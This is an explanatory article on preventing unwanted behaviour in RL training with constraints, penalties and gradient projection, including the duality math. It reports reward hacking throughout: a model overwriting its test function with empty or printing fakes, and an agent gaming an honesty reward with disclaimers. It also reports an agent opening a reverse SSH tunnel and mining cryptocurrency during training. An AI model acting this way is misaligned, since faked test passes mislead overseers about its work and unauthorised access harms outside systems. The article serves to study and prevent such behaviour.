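# Inequality constraints versus penalties for keeping unwanted behaviours out of RL training

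## The problem and the three approaches

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model acts, a scoring rule gives the result a number, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have used RL to teach robots to walk and programs to play games, and developers of large language models now routinely use it after a model has learned to predict text. The scoring rule rarely captures everything the developers care about, so a model can learn to score well without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

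Developers who know which behaviour they want to keep out of RL training, and can measure it, have three options. They can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the behaviour appears. They can set a limit on the behaviour and interfere only when training would exceed it. Or they can edit each training update so that it leaves the behaviour unchanged. All three can use the same measurement and sometimes produce much the same model, so they are easy to confuse. They differ in what they can guarantee and in what happens during training.

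### A model that overwrites its tests

A developer who wants a model to write correct programs usually runs each program against a set of tests and rewards the model when the tests pass, but an incorrect program can also pass. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation of frontier coding models, lists known ways this can happen: a model can edit or delete the tests, write code that handles only the inputs in the tests, or exit early with a success status.

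In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a small version of this problem. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model with about four billion parameters, on medium and hard exercises from the programming site LeetCode. A solution earned 3.0 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. The tests were in a function named `run_tests()`, and a loophole in the environment let the model replace this function by defining its own with the same name. All ten training runs without a safeguard ended in reward hacking, even though nobody prompted the model to cheat.

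*Steering RL Training*, an earlier account of the same loophole, shows how fast this happens. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. It found the loophole within about 80 to 100 updates, and by the end of training it hacked in about 79% of its answers to evaluation problems, even though the evaluation varied the name of the test function. Some of the fake tests contained only a `return` statement, and others printed the test values without checking them. In a further 14% of answers, the model replaced the tests even though it had solved the problem correctly.

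### How training picks up the hack

In RL terms, the model is a policy π, which assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text. In the coding case, we can safely treat a whole answer as one action. Training changes the policy by adjusting its parameters θ, the numbers inside the network.

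One complete attempt at a task is an episode, and its return is the sum of the rewards along the way. Later rewards usually count for a little less, through a discount factor γ at or just below 1. Chance plays a part in every episode, so training aims at the average, the expected return:

J_R(π) = E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … )

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a language model. Policy-gradient methods instead sample some episodes and estimate which way to move the parameters. In the simplest form, with R for the return of the sampled action, the estimate and the step are:

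g = E( R · ∇ log π(a|s) ),  θ_new = θ + ηg

The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled action more probable, and η sets the step size. The update raises an action's probability more when its return is high.

Wong and colleagues used a variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples 16 answers to the same problem and scores each one against the group's average. On a hard problem, 15 answers might compile but fail, while one overwrites the tests. The failures earn 0.5 each and the hack earns 3.5, so the average is about 0.69. The hack is 2.81 above the average and each failure is 0.19 below it, so the update pushes the hack up fifteen times as hard as it pushes any single failure down. An honest solution would have received the same push. The next batch of answers comes from the altered policy and contains more hacks, which earn more reward.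 Easier problems weaken this loop, presumably because some of the reward then goes to honest solutions. With an easier set of exercises, only 60% of the unprotected runs ended in hacking.

### Cost, limit and the constrained problem

The reward cannot distinguish a hack from a solution, so the developers need a separate number, the cost c, to measure the unwanted behaviour. In the coding case, c is 1 when an answer passes its own version of the tests but fails the real ones, and 0 otherwise. The expected cost J_C(π) has the same formula as the expected return, with c in place of r. When the cost is 0 or 1 and each episode has one answer, J_C(π) is the share of answers that hack, which was about 0.79 at the end of the unprotected runs in *Steering RL Training*. The limit, d, is the highest expected cost the developers will accept, for example 0.01.

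With these pieces the problem becomes a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP):

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The standard model of RL is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The standard reference for the constrained version is Altman's engineering book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). It considers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. The policies that meet these constraints form the feasible set. If there are several unwanted behaviours, each gets its own cost and limit. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for such problems, counts a policy as feasible only if it meets every limit.

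Because the constraint is an inequality, policies within the limit are compared only on reward. Under a limit of 1%, a policy that hacks in 0.2% of its answers ranks no higher than one that hacks in 0.9% if both earn the same reward.

### Three places to intervene

A reward penalty acts on the reward. It replaces r with r − λc, where λ is a fixed weight, and training then proceeds as usual:

maximise J_R(π) − λJ_C(π)

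In the coding case, λ = 3.0 exactly cancels the reward a hack earns from its fake tests, so the hack scores no higher than a program that merely compiles. But setting λ does not specify how much hacking will remain after training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this a central criticism of fixed penalties, because the coefficient sets a trade-off rather than a level for the unwanted quantity. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, encountered this problem with simulated robots that had to keep their average motor torque below 25%. The same weight, λ = 0.1, resulted in average torque of 13.6% for a two-legged walker and 28.5% for a humanoid.

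One-sided enforcement acts on the feasible set of policies. The reward stays as it is, training takes its ordinary step, and a correction follows only if the step lands outside the feasible set:

θ_new = the point nearest to θ + ηg at which J_C ≤ d

A step that lands inside the allowed region stays unchanged. Developers can also add a penalty to the reward to discourage the policy from exceeding the same limit, d. The penalty can be rectified, so that it applies only to the excess over d, or weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls otherwise.

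Two-sided projection acts on the update. Let g_C be the direction in which the expected cost rises fastest. The method subtracts from g whatever part of it lies along that direction:

θ_new = θ + η( g − (g·g_C / ‖g_C‖²) g_C )

To a first approximation, the remaining step leaves the cost unchanged. A variant steers the cost to an exact value d from both sides, which turns the inequality into the equality J_C = d. Some methods choose what to remove without measuring a cost. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) keep each gradient inside a clean reference subspace, a restricted set of directions. In their experiments on mathematical reasoning, this delayed the model's use of shortcuts rather than preventing it.

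The approaches come apart most clearly when the model is well below the limit or well above it. Take a limit of 1% on hacking:

| Approach | Acts on | Policy hacks in 0.5% of answers | Policy hacks in 3% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | the reward | charges for every hack | charges for every hack, at the same price |
| One-sided enforcement | the feasible set of policies | does nothing unless the next step would pass 1% | moves the policy back to 1% |
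| Two-sided projection | the update | holds the rate near 0.5% | holds the rate near 3% |

The basic projection formula does not include the limit. It therefore removes the part of an update that would have reduced a bad habit, and a model that starts training with the habit keeps it. This would matter little for Qwen3-4B, which almost never hacked before training.

### Four meanings of "guarantee"

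Researchers use "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. Let π_k be the policy after update k, and K the number of updates.

The claim may be only that the final policy meets the limit, J_C(π_K) ≤ d. Tessler and colleagues proved that their method, which adjusts λ during training, converges with probability 1 to a policy that meets the limit, assuming that every local minimum of the penalty they train on is feasible. This assumption is plausible for a robot with a torque limit, since applying no torque both satisfies the limit and minimises the penalty. It is much harder to check for a large network. The theorem also applies only in the long run and puts no bound on the policies along the way.

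A limit on the average over training, (1/K) Σ J_C(π_k) ≤ d, looks like a weaker claim but is quite different, because safe policies can offset unsafe ones. If the hacking rate alternates between 0% and 2% from one update to the next, the average is 1% and meets a limit of 1%, although every second policy breaks it. Theorists avoid this cancellation by counting only the positive excesses, Σ max(0, J_C(π_k) − d), known as strong violation. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) also does not let a low cost at one step of an episode offset an excess at another, but its method permits violations during exploration and bounds their total. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) rightly lists strong violation and convergence of the last policy as separate properties when it compares algorithms, since a run can violate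 the limit badly midway and still end with a good policy.

The claim that every intermediate policy meets the limit, J_C(π_k) ≤ d for all k, is much stronger and implies both of the claims above. Ramirez and colleagues point out that some constrained methods achieve this by construction if training starts from a feasible point and the feasible set has a convenient structure, such as one that makes projection easy to compute. With large neural networks, the feasible set usually has no such structure. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sorts published algorithms by whether they guarantee safety only after convergence or during training too. Among the methods that learn by interacting with an environment under a limit on expected cumulative cost, it marks only DOPE as safe during training. It lists no safety guarantee for the method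 of Tessler and colleagues, even though that method has a convergence theorem, which suggests that the word "guarantee" is used loosely.

Finally, the claim may cover every episode. If C(τ) is the total cost of one episode τ, the requirement is that C(τ) ≤ d with probability 1. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses separate notation for C(τ) and its average, which is useful because the ordinary CMDP limits only the average. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) imposes the stricter requirement even during training, and gives planetary exploration and healthcare as examples of settings that need it. This requirement usually lowers the reward, as Wachi and colleagues note, because it leaves the policy fewer options.

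### Why a limit on the average permits bad episodes

Each run in the coding experiment lasted 400 updates with 256 answers per update, or 102,400 answers in total. A 1% limit on hacks would allow about a thousand of them over such a run without any policy exceeding the limit. An algorithm that produced this result would not be at fault, because it would have met the constraint.

An average cost also doesn't show how severe individual episodes are. A hundred episodes with a cost of 1 each have the same mean as ninety-nine harmless episodes and one with a cost of 100. If the cost can be negative, as a harmfulness score may be, very safe answers can offset harmful ones in the average.

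When the cost counts unsafe steps, a limit on the average cost also limits the share of episodes that contain any unsafe step. The probability that an episode contains an unsafe step is at most the expected number of such steps, so an expected count of 0.01 means that at most 1% of episodes are unsafe. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to episodes of T + 1 steps by assigning a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T+1) to each safe one. The total cost of an episode is then the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If its expected value is zero or less, the probability of an unsafe episode is at most δ. This guarantee is exact without discounting, and with a discount factor γ below 1 the error shrinks as γ approaches 1.

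The conversion works in only one direction. If a policy enters unsafe states in one episode out of a thousand and stays there for fifty steps, its expected count of unsafe steps per episode is 0.05. This exceeds a limit of 0.01, even though 99.9% of episodes have no unsafe steps.

### When violations during training matter

If training takes place in a closed simulator and the developers keep only the final policy, they may need a guarantee about just that policy. For example, a fake test on a LeetCode exercise during training hurts nobody.

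When an agent has tools, its actions during training can affect systems outside the model. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an agent that writes and runs code. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, and the team at first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. They then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In one case the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address, creating a remote-access channel that gets around filters on incoming traffic. It had also diverted computing power to cryptocurrency mining. No task prompt had asked for either. According to *CheatBench* (2026), Anthropic went back to an earlier copy of a model after agents in one training run learned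 to game a reward for honesty with excessive disclaimers. A developer can do the same with an agent like ROME, but this does not undo a connection the agent has already made to someone else's machine.

Violations also affect later training, because the policy learns from its own outputs. *Countdown-Code* (2026) offers indirect evidence that a habit is easier to prevent than to remove. In its experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first learned from example answers containing hacks. Penalties and prompt changes during RL then brought hacking below 20%. When the researchers instead removed the hacks from the examples beforehand, hacking stayed near zero throughout RL. Because the model learned the habit from the examples and not from RL, the comparison does not measure how well a model recovers from a violation in mid-training.

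It is less clear whether a learned hack spreads to other behaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, worked to reproduce a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which models that discovered hacks in coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated evaluations. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found far less spread: the model sometimes discovered new hacks in new environments, but its behaviour changed little beyond seeking easy reward. Anthropic's experiment also included fine-tuning on synthetic documents, which may explain part of the difference.

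## When a penalty gives the same result as a constraint

A standard method converts a limit on unwanted behaviour into a penalty weight. Under mild conditions, this method gives the correct value for the best reward achievable within the limit. Training with that weight can still produce a policy that breaks the limit, and a problem with only one decision shows why.

Suppose a model faces exercises that are too hard for it. On each one it can take a shortcut, which has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or work honestly, which has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. If it takes the shortcut with probability p, then J_R = p and J_C = p. The developers set the limit d at 0.3, which is far higher than a real limit on cheating would be but keeps the arithmetic simple. Every extra shortcut adds reward, so the best policy within the limit takes the shortcut 30% of the time and earns an average reward of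 0.3.

### Turning the limit into a price

The conversion starts from a function called the Lagrangian, which combines the reward, the cost and the limit:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ( J_C(π) − d ),  λ ≥ 0

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The Lagrangian falls by λ for each unit of expected cost above the limit d and rises by λ for each unit below it. Because the term λd is the same for every policy, maximising the Lagrangian for a fixed λ is the same as maximising J_R − λJ_C, the objective with an ordinary reward penalty.

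The constrained problem can also be written in terms of the Lagrangian L. If a policy π exceeds the limit, L falls without bound as λ grows. If π is within the limit, the smallest value of L over λ is J_R(π), at λ = 0. Maximising this smallest value over all policies therefore gives P*, the best reward available within the limit.

The dual problem reverses the order. It fixes the price first and then lets the policy respond:

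D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ),  D* = min over λ ≥ 0 of D(λ)

The penalty is never positive for a policy within the limit, so its L is at least its reward. Every D(λ) is therefore at least P*, and D* is the tightest of these upper bounds. The difference D* − P* is the duality gap. The dual problem is attractive because it has only one unknown per limit and D is always convex, so gradient descent on λ can find the minimum if D can be computed.

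In the shortcut example, L = (1 − λ)p + 0.3λ. When λ is below 1, the best response is p = 1, which gives D = 1 − 0.7λ. When λ is above 1, the best response is p = 0, which gives D = 0.3λ. The two lines meet at λ = 1, where D and P* are both 0.3, so the gap is zero. The optimal multiplier, λ* = 1, is also the rate at which the best reward grows as the developers loosen the limit, so raising d from 0.30 to 0.31 raises P* by 0.01.

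### Why the gap is zero

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the same holds for CMDPs in general, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and the problem satisfies Slater's condition. This condition requires at least one policy that lies strictly inside every limit, which for a single limit means J_C(π) < d. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as a margin, the largest amount by which a single policy can stay below every limit. Slater's condition holds when the margin is positive. In the shortcut example the margin is 0.3, because the honest policy has no cost.

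The result is surprising because expected return over many steps is not a concave function of the policy, and non-concave problems often have a duality gap. The proof instead describes each policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends in each state taking each action. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, there is a third whose occupancy measure is the average of theirs. If one policy earns 10 under a limit of 0.1 and another earns 20 under a limit of 0.3, some policy earns 15 under a limit of 0.2. The curve of best reward against limit is therefore concave, and Slater's condition ensures that a line of finite slope λ* touches it from above at d.

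An example from Ramirez and colleagues shows the effect of a dent. The task is to choose the x between 0 and π/2 that minimises cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.3, the lowest allowed value of cos x is about 0.95. If a penalty with a fixed weight on sin x replaces the limit, a weight below 1 gives x = π/2, where sin x is 1, far over the limit, and a weight above 1 gives x = 0. At a weight of exactly 1, both endpoints minimise the penalised objective, but the constrained solution does not. The dual value is 0.70, so the gap is about 0.25.

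Randomisation would close this gap. Choosing π/2 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise keeps the average of sin x at 0.3 and brings the average of cos x down to 0.70. The example allows only a single x, but RL policies can randomise between actions in this way, so the non-convexity that Ramirez and colleagues emphasise is a smaller problem for CMDPs than for deep learning in general.

The duality gap does not disappear altogether, because the theorem covers all possible policies and a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that the dual value falls short of P* by at most an amount proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and ε measures the network's worst-state error in approximating any policy. They conclude that there is "(almost) no price to pay". In a public review for NeurIPS 2019, where the paper was published, one reviewer thought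 this was exaggerated. When γ is 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the error by 100. Training also rarely finds the accurate network whose existence approximation theory guarantees.

The same reviewer called it a strong assumption that a feasible policy exists, since developers can write down any requirements they like. This is a fair concern when many requirements may conflict. It matters less for a single limit on a behaviour that the model rarely shows before training. Qwen3-4B, for example, started training with a hacking rate below the 1% limit.

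### The same value without the same policy

A zero gap means that the highest penalised score at λ* equals the best reward within the limit. It does not mean that a policy with the highest penalised score is within the limit. In the shortcut example, no fixed weight reliably leads to 30%:

| Fixed weight on the cost | Share of shortcuts that maximises the penalised reward | Within the limit of 30%? |
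|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 100% | No |
| Exactly 1 | Every share ties | Only if the tie happens to break that way |
| Above 1 | 0% | Yes, but it gives up all the available reward |

Computing the correct multiplier doesn't help. At a weight of 1, the shortcut and honest work both earn a net reward of zero. This makes the policy gradient zero, so the policy stays where it started, apart from random drift.

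*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves that every optimal policy for the constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, but that the set of maximisers can be much larger. In its example, an agent moves between three regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them, and otherwise as much time as possible in the third. Choosing at random between the two moves available in each region solves the problem. If the weighted reward gives both required regions weights below 1, the best policy neglects at least one of them. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same weighted reward.

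Ties like this are probably common. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a CMDP often has only randomised ones. In that case, the penalised problem at λ* also has a deterministic maximiser, which cannot solve the constrained problem.

A curved objective can remove the tie. Developers often add a term to RL training that keeps a language model's outputs varied or close to those of the starting model. Suppose the shortcut example has a bonus of 0.1 times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. The best share of shortcuts then satisfies

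p / (1 − p) = exp( (1 − λ) / 0.1 )

A fixed weight of about 1.085 now gives 30% shortcuts as the only solution. This agrees with Ramirez and colleagues' result for convex problems, that the correct weight uniquely recovers the constrained solution if the objective is strictly convex. But the weight has to be accurate, since 1.0 gives 50% shortcuts and 1.2 gives 12%. The correct weight also changes with the size of the bonus.

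### Penalising only the excess

A rectified penalty, which applies only to the excess over the limit, solves the original problem without an entropy bonus:

F(π) = J_R(π) − κ max( 0, J_C(π) − d )

In the shortcut example, the score rises with p at a slope of 1 until p reaches 0.3. Beyond that point the slope is 1 − κ, so if κ is greater than 1, the score falls and the only maximum is at p = 0.3. With κ = 2, a policy that takes the shortcut 20% of the time scores 0.2, one at 30% scores 0.3, and one at 50% scores 0.1. Every κ above 1 gives the same maximum, which makes κ much easier to choose than the weight of an ordinary penalty.

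Mathematicians call such a penalty exact, because a finite weight reproduces the constrained solution. *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization* (Burke, 1991) traces the idea to papers by Eremin in 1966 and Zangwill in 1967. If κ is strictly greater than λ*, the policies that maximise F are exactly the solutions of the constrained problem. Mangasarian proved a version of this result for convex problems with several constraints, in which the weight must exceed the largest multiplier (*Sufficiency of Exact Penalty Minimization*, 1983).

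For a CMDP, the proof takes only a few lines. Because the gap is zero, no policy has a Lagrangian above P* at λ*, so every policy satisfies

J_R(π) ≤ P* + λ*( J_C(π) − d ) ≤ P* + λ* max( 0, J_C(π) − d )

Subtracting the rectified penalty from both sides gives

F(π) ≤ P* − (κ − λ*) max( 0, J_C(π) − d )

When κ is greater than λ*, any policy that exceeds the limit scores strictly less than P*. The constrained optimum scores P*, and so does any other policy within the limit that gets the same reward.

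The penalty weight κ must be strictly greater than the multiplier. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, brought exact penalties into deep RL with a theorem that also allows κ to equal the multiplier. That condition is slightly too permissive, because in the shortcut example every share from 30% to 100% scores 0.3 when κ = 1. The theorem also covers only the small optimisation problem that the algorithm solves at each update, so it does not establish that training as a whole ends at the constrained optimum.

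The penalty needs the kink at the limit to give the same result as the constraint. If developers square the excess to make the penalty smooth, the best share of shortcuts in the example is 0.3 + 1/(2κ), once κ is large enough to keep it below 1. This share is 40% for κ = 5 and 31% for κ = 50, and it stays above 30% for any finite κ. *CSPO* notes that smooth penalties typically need an infinite weight to be exact.

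The rectification also has to apply to the average of c, not to each answer separately. Applied per answer, the penalty is κ max(0, c − 0.3). Since c is either 0 or 1, this equals 0.7κ for every shortcut and 0 for honest work, so it is an ordinary reward penalty again and leads to 0% or 100%. Training can only estimate the average from a batch. With 256 answers and a true rate of 30%, the estimate has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points, so near the limit the penalty switches on and off partly by chance. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) points out a related problem, which is that training needs separate estimates of the excess and of its gradient, and a mismatch between them biases the update.

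Developers do not know λ* in advance, but a policy strictly inside the limit gives an upper bound on it. If π_s is such a policy, then

λ* ≤ ( P* − J_R(π_s) ) / ( d − J_C(π_s) )

For the honest policy in the example, this bound is 0.3/0.3 = 1, which equals the true multiplier. Mangasarian shows that it improves on Zangwill's bound, which adds 1 to the numerator and would give about 4.3 here. Since P* is also unknown, developers would have to replace it with something larger, such as the maximum possible reward. This makes the bound loose when the limit is small. With a limit of 0.01 and a maximum reward of 1, the bound is 100, although the true multiplier is still 1.

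The theorem still holds when the weight is far too large, but training can suffer. *CSPO* warns that large weights amplify the noise in the gradient and can make the policy too cautious. Zhang and colleagues also estimate their penalty from states that the previous policy visited, and the worst-case error of this estimate grows in proportion to κ.

### A limit of zero

For many unwanted behaviours, developers would prefer a limit of zero. In the shortcut example the constrained optimum is then p = 0, and any fixed weight above 1 produces it. This is a special case of the exact-penalty result. A cost that is never negative cannot fall below a limit of zero, so the excess over the limit is simply the cost:

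max( 0, J_C(π) − 0 ) = J_C(π)

The reward penalty and the rectified penalty are now the same, so training can penalise each answer separately, without estimating whether the average is over the limit. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, the best policy under any fixed penalty above 3.0 would never hack, provided the developers could detect every hack.

But Slater's condition fails when the limit is zero, because no policy can have an expected cost below zero. The margin used by Stradi and colleagues is then zero, so the bound on λ*, which divides by that margin, is undefined. The effect on the multiplier depends on the problem.

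In the shortcut example, the dual function becomes D(λ) = max(0, 1 − λ). Its minimum is 0, which equals P*, so there is still no gap. It reaches this minimum at every λ ≥ 1, so the correct multiplier is no longer unique, and there is no largest one. A finite multiplier exists here because the problem is linear in the occupancy measure, and Mangasarian's theorem requires only that linear constraints be satisfiable. The same is true of any CMDP with finitely many states and actions. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum answer length fits this description, if it can represent every policy.

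With a continuous range of actions, there may be no finite multiplier. Suppose the model can choose how far to take a shortcut, from x = 0 to x = 1, with reward x and a constraint that x² must not exceed a limit d. For small x, x² is much smaller than the reward, so a fixed penalty λx² doesn't deter a slight shortcut. If λ is at least 0.5, the best choice is x = 1/(2λ), which is small for a large weight but never zero, so no fixed penalty matches a limit of zero. With a positive limit, the multiplier is finite but grows as the limit tightens, from 5 at d = 0.01 to 50 at d = 0.0001. Burke shows that a finite exact weight exists if and only if the problem is calm, which means that, near the solution, loosening the limit slightly improves the objective by no more than a fixed multiple of the amount of loosening. Here the best reward is √d, which rises infinitely steeply at zero, so the problem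 is not calm when the limit is zero.

In primal-dual training, a limit of zero also means that the multiplier can rise but not fall, because the usual update adds η(J_C − d) to it, and this amount is never negative when d is zero. A language model gives every answer some probability, so its expected cost never quite reaches zero and the multiplier keeps growing. Ramirez and colleagues recommend watching for a multiplier that never stops growing, as a sign that no policy can satisfy the constraint. With a limit of zero, this can happen even when the constraint is satisfiable. Developers can avoid the problem by capping the multiplier or choosing a small positive limit.

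### Making the multiplier part of the state

For positive limits, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose a different repair, called state augmentation. The policy receives the current multiplier as an extra input. During training, the algorithm draws many values of λ at random and teaches the policy to maximise the penalised reward for each one, which ordinary RL can do. When the policy is in use, λ changes according to the costs it incurs:

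λ_new = max( 0, λ + η(c − d) )

In the shortcut example, the trained policy takes the shortcut when λ is below 1 and works honestly when λ is above 1. Suppose η is 0.1 and λ starts at 0. Each shortcut raises λ by 0.07 and each honest answer lowers it by 0.03. The model takes 15 shortcuts in a row, which brings λ to 1.05, and then switches between honest answers and shortcuts as λ moves above and below 1. λ stays near 1 when there are about three shortcuts for every seven honest answers, so the model takes the shortcut about 30% of the time, a rate that no fixed weight could produce.

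As long as the multiplier λ stays above zero, the number of shortcuts the model has taken beyond its allowance equals λ/η. In this example λ never exceeds 1.07, so the model is never more than 10.7 shortcuts over its allowance. After 1,000 answers, it has taken at most 310 shortcuts in total.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version. If some policy is strictly inside every limit, the rewards are bounded and the measured averages are unbiased, then the long-run average meets every limit with probability 1. The long-run reward falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times η. They tested the method on an agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. The agent met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

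This guarantee applies only to the average over the sequence of answers, not to any single policy. At any moment the model in the shortcut example takes the shortcut either always or never, so the developers cannot stop updating λ and release the model with the last value. They have to keep measuring the cost after release, which may be difficult if the cost depends on hidden tests or human labels. They also have to accept bursts of the unwanted behaviour, including the 15 shortcuts at the start.

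Ordinary primal-dual training goes through similar swings, which can make the multiplier oscillate. It responds more slowly because the policy has to relearn its behaviour each time λ crosses the threshold. An alternative is to save the policies from the whole run and pick one at random for each episode. This gives the right average without updating λ after training, but storing thousands of copies of a large network is impractical.

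### Whether one reward can express a limit

Many RL researchers accept the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal can be expressed as maximising a single scalar reward. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues present their three-region problem as a task that constrained RL can solve but a fixed weighting of rewards cannot. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that this rules out only weighted sums of the original rewards, and that a better-designed reward might succeed.

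In the shortcut example, the cleverer reward also fails if it depends only on the current state and action. Any such reward assigns one value to the shortcut and one to honest work. If the values differ, the best policy always picks the option with the larger value, and if they are equal, all policies tie, so no choice of values makes 30% the only optimal rate.

A reward that depends on the past can do better. In state augmentation, the policy maximises one scalar reward, r − λ(c − d), and λ is part of the state. The reward hypothesis therefore holds in a weaker form, because a scalar reward can produce behaviour that meets the limit if the model can observe how much of its allowance it has used. The rectified penalty also reaches 30%, but it depends on the policy's average cost, so adding up rewards from separate answers cannot reproduce it.

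In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) argue that the practical side matters more, because even if a suitable reward exists, it may be too complicated for a person to write. They trained a simulated agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, and tried seven weights for the penalty on looking away. Several worked well. When they added a second requirement, to stay off lava 99% of the time, only two of the 49 combinations of weights gave a policy that met both requirements and performed well. With a third, not to run out of energy, none of the 343 combinations did. A finer search might have found one, but each combination takes a full training run to test.

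### The case for constraints and the case for penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue that developers should use constraints by default for any non-negotiable requirement. Their argument covers deep learning as a whole, and they object to penalties that put a fixed weight on the cost itself. They explicitly exempt penalties on the excess over the limit, which they consider a proper method for constrained problems.

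They argue that a fixed weight may have no correct value, as in the cosine example, and that finding a good value when one exists takes repeated training runs. In one experiment, they wanted a network with only half of its parameters active. Searching for a fixed weight that achieved this took seven full training runs, while a constrained method could do it in one. In another, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target. When the researchers used the same 20 values as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier, 15 of them reached it. The constrained classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search between two of the weights might well have succeeded. These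 are small supervised tasks, so they support the claim that step sizes are easier to tune than weights but provide little evidence about RL.

The remaining argument for constraints is accountability. Anyone can check a stated limit of 1% against the finished model, and raising it to 2% is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. This seems right, and it applies equally well to RL. It also supports using the rectified penalty, because that penalty contains the limit explicitly.

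The best argument for penalties is that many quantities have no natural threshold. A developer may want a model to be less verbose without knowing what length is acceptable, and a hard limit would create a sharp boundary where none exists. Ramirez and colleagues accept this and recommend penalties for such preferences. Thresholds can also be awkward to set, and Roy and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers first had to train an agent without constraints to find out what costs were typical. Roy and colleagues instead use costs of 0 or 1, so that the limit becomes a frequency, such as 1% of steps. This works well for test-overwriting, but less well for behaviours that come in degrees.

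Even when there is a threshold, developers may prefer less of the behaviour than it allows. But if hacks earn reward, the constrained optimum includes as much hacking as the limit permits, as in the example, where the model takes the shortcut exactly 30% of the time. Developers can combine the two approaches, using a limit for the requirement and a small penalty for the preference.

Penalties are also simpler. They need no multiplier, they change only the reward in the training code, and moderate tuning often gives an adequate result. Ramirez and colleagues reply that a Lagrangian method keeps most of the same code and added only about 5% and 2% to the running time in their two tests. They concede that constrained training can oscillate or diverge. In their cosine example, the plain method fails, and the multiplier needs a damped update to converge. A policy that meets a limit on the training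 data may still exceed it on new data, though a penalty offers no more protection against this.

When the limit is zero and a finite multiplier exists, any sufficiently large penalty weight should in theory give the same policy as the constraint, so a fixed penalty needs little tuning. The objections to fixed weights are much stronger when the best policy should reach the limit but not exceed it, as with the 25% cap on motor torque in Tessler and colleagues' experiments.

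## How one-sided and two-sided projection work

At every update, a projection method calculates how much the reward step would change the cost and subtracts just enough from the step to prevent that change. It acts as a penalty whose weight is recomputed each time, so developers do not have to search for the right weight.

### Deriving the two rules

Let u be the step that ordinary reward training would take. From here on, c stands for the gradient of the expected cost J_C, not for the cost of a single answer. If training takes a step v, the cost changes by about v·c:

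J_C(θ + v) ≈ J_C(θ) + v·c

The one-sided rule looks for the step closest to u that does not raise the cost:

minimise ½‖v − u‖² subject to v·c ≤ 0

If u·c is zero or negative, u already meets the condition and v = u. Otherwise the closest allowed step lies on the edge of the allowed region, where v·c = 0. The shortest path from u to that edge runs along c, so v = u − νc for some number ν. Setting (u − νc)·c to zero gives ν = u·c/‖c‖². A single formula covers both cases:

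one-sided: v = u − max(0, u·c) c / ‖c‖²

The two-sided rule requires v·c = 0 whatever the direction of u. The calculation is the same, except that ν can now be negative:

two-sided: v = u − (u·c) c / ‖c‖²

A reward penalty gives v = u − λc, with the step size absorbed into λ. All three rules subtract a multiple of c, and they differ only in how they set the multiple. Suppose c = (0, 1), so that only the second parameter affects the cost:

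| Rule | Step when u = (3, 1) | Step when u = (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | (3, 1) | (3, −1) |
| Penalty with λ = 0.5 | (3, 0.5) | (3, −1.5) |
| One-sided | (3, 0) | (3, −1) |
| Two-sided | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |

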